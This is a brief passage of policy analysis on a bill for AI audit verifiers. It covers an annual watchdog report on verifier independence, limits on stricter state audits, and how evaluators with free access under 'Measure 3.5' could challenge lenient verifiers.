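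The bill would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry. However, its limits on state law would stop California or New York from adding a stricter audit if the federal system became too lenient. Evaluators who get free access under a rule like Measure 3.5 don't depend on an audit fee, so they could challenge a lenient verifier's findings, as long as the provider couldn't deny them access for being critical.
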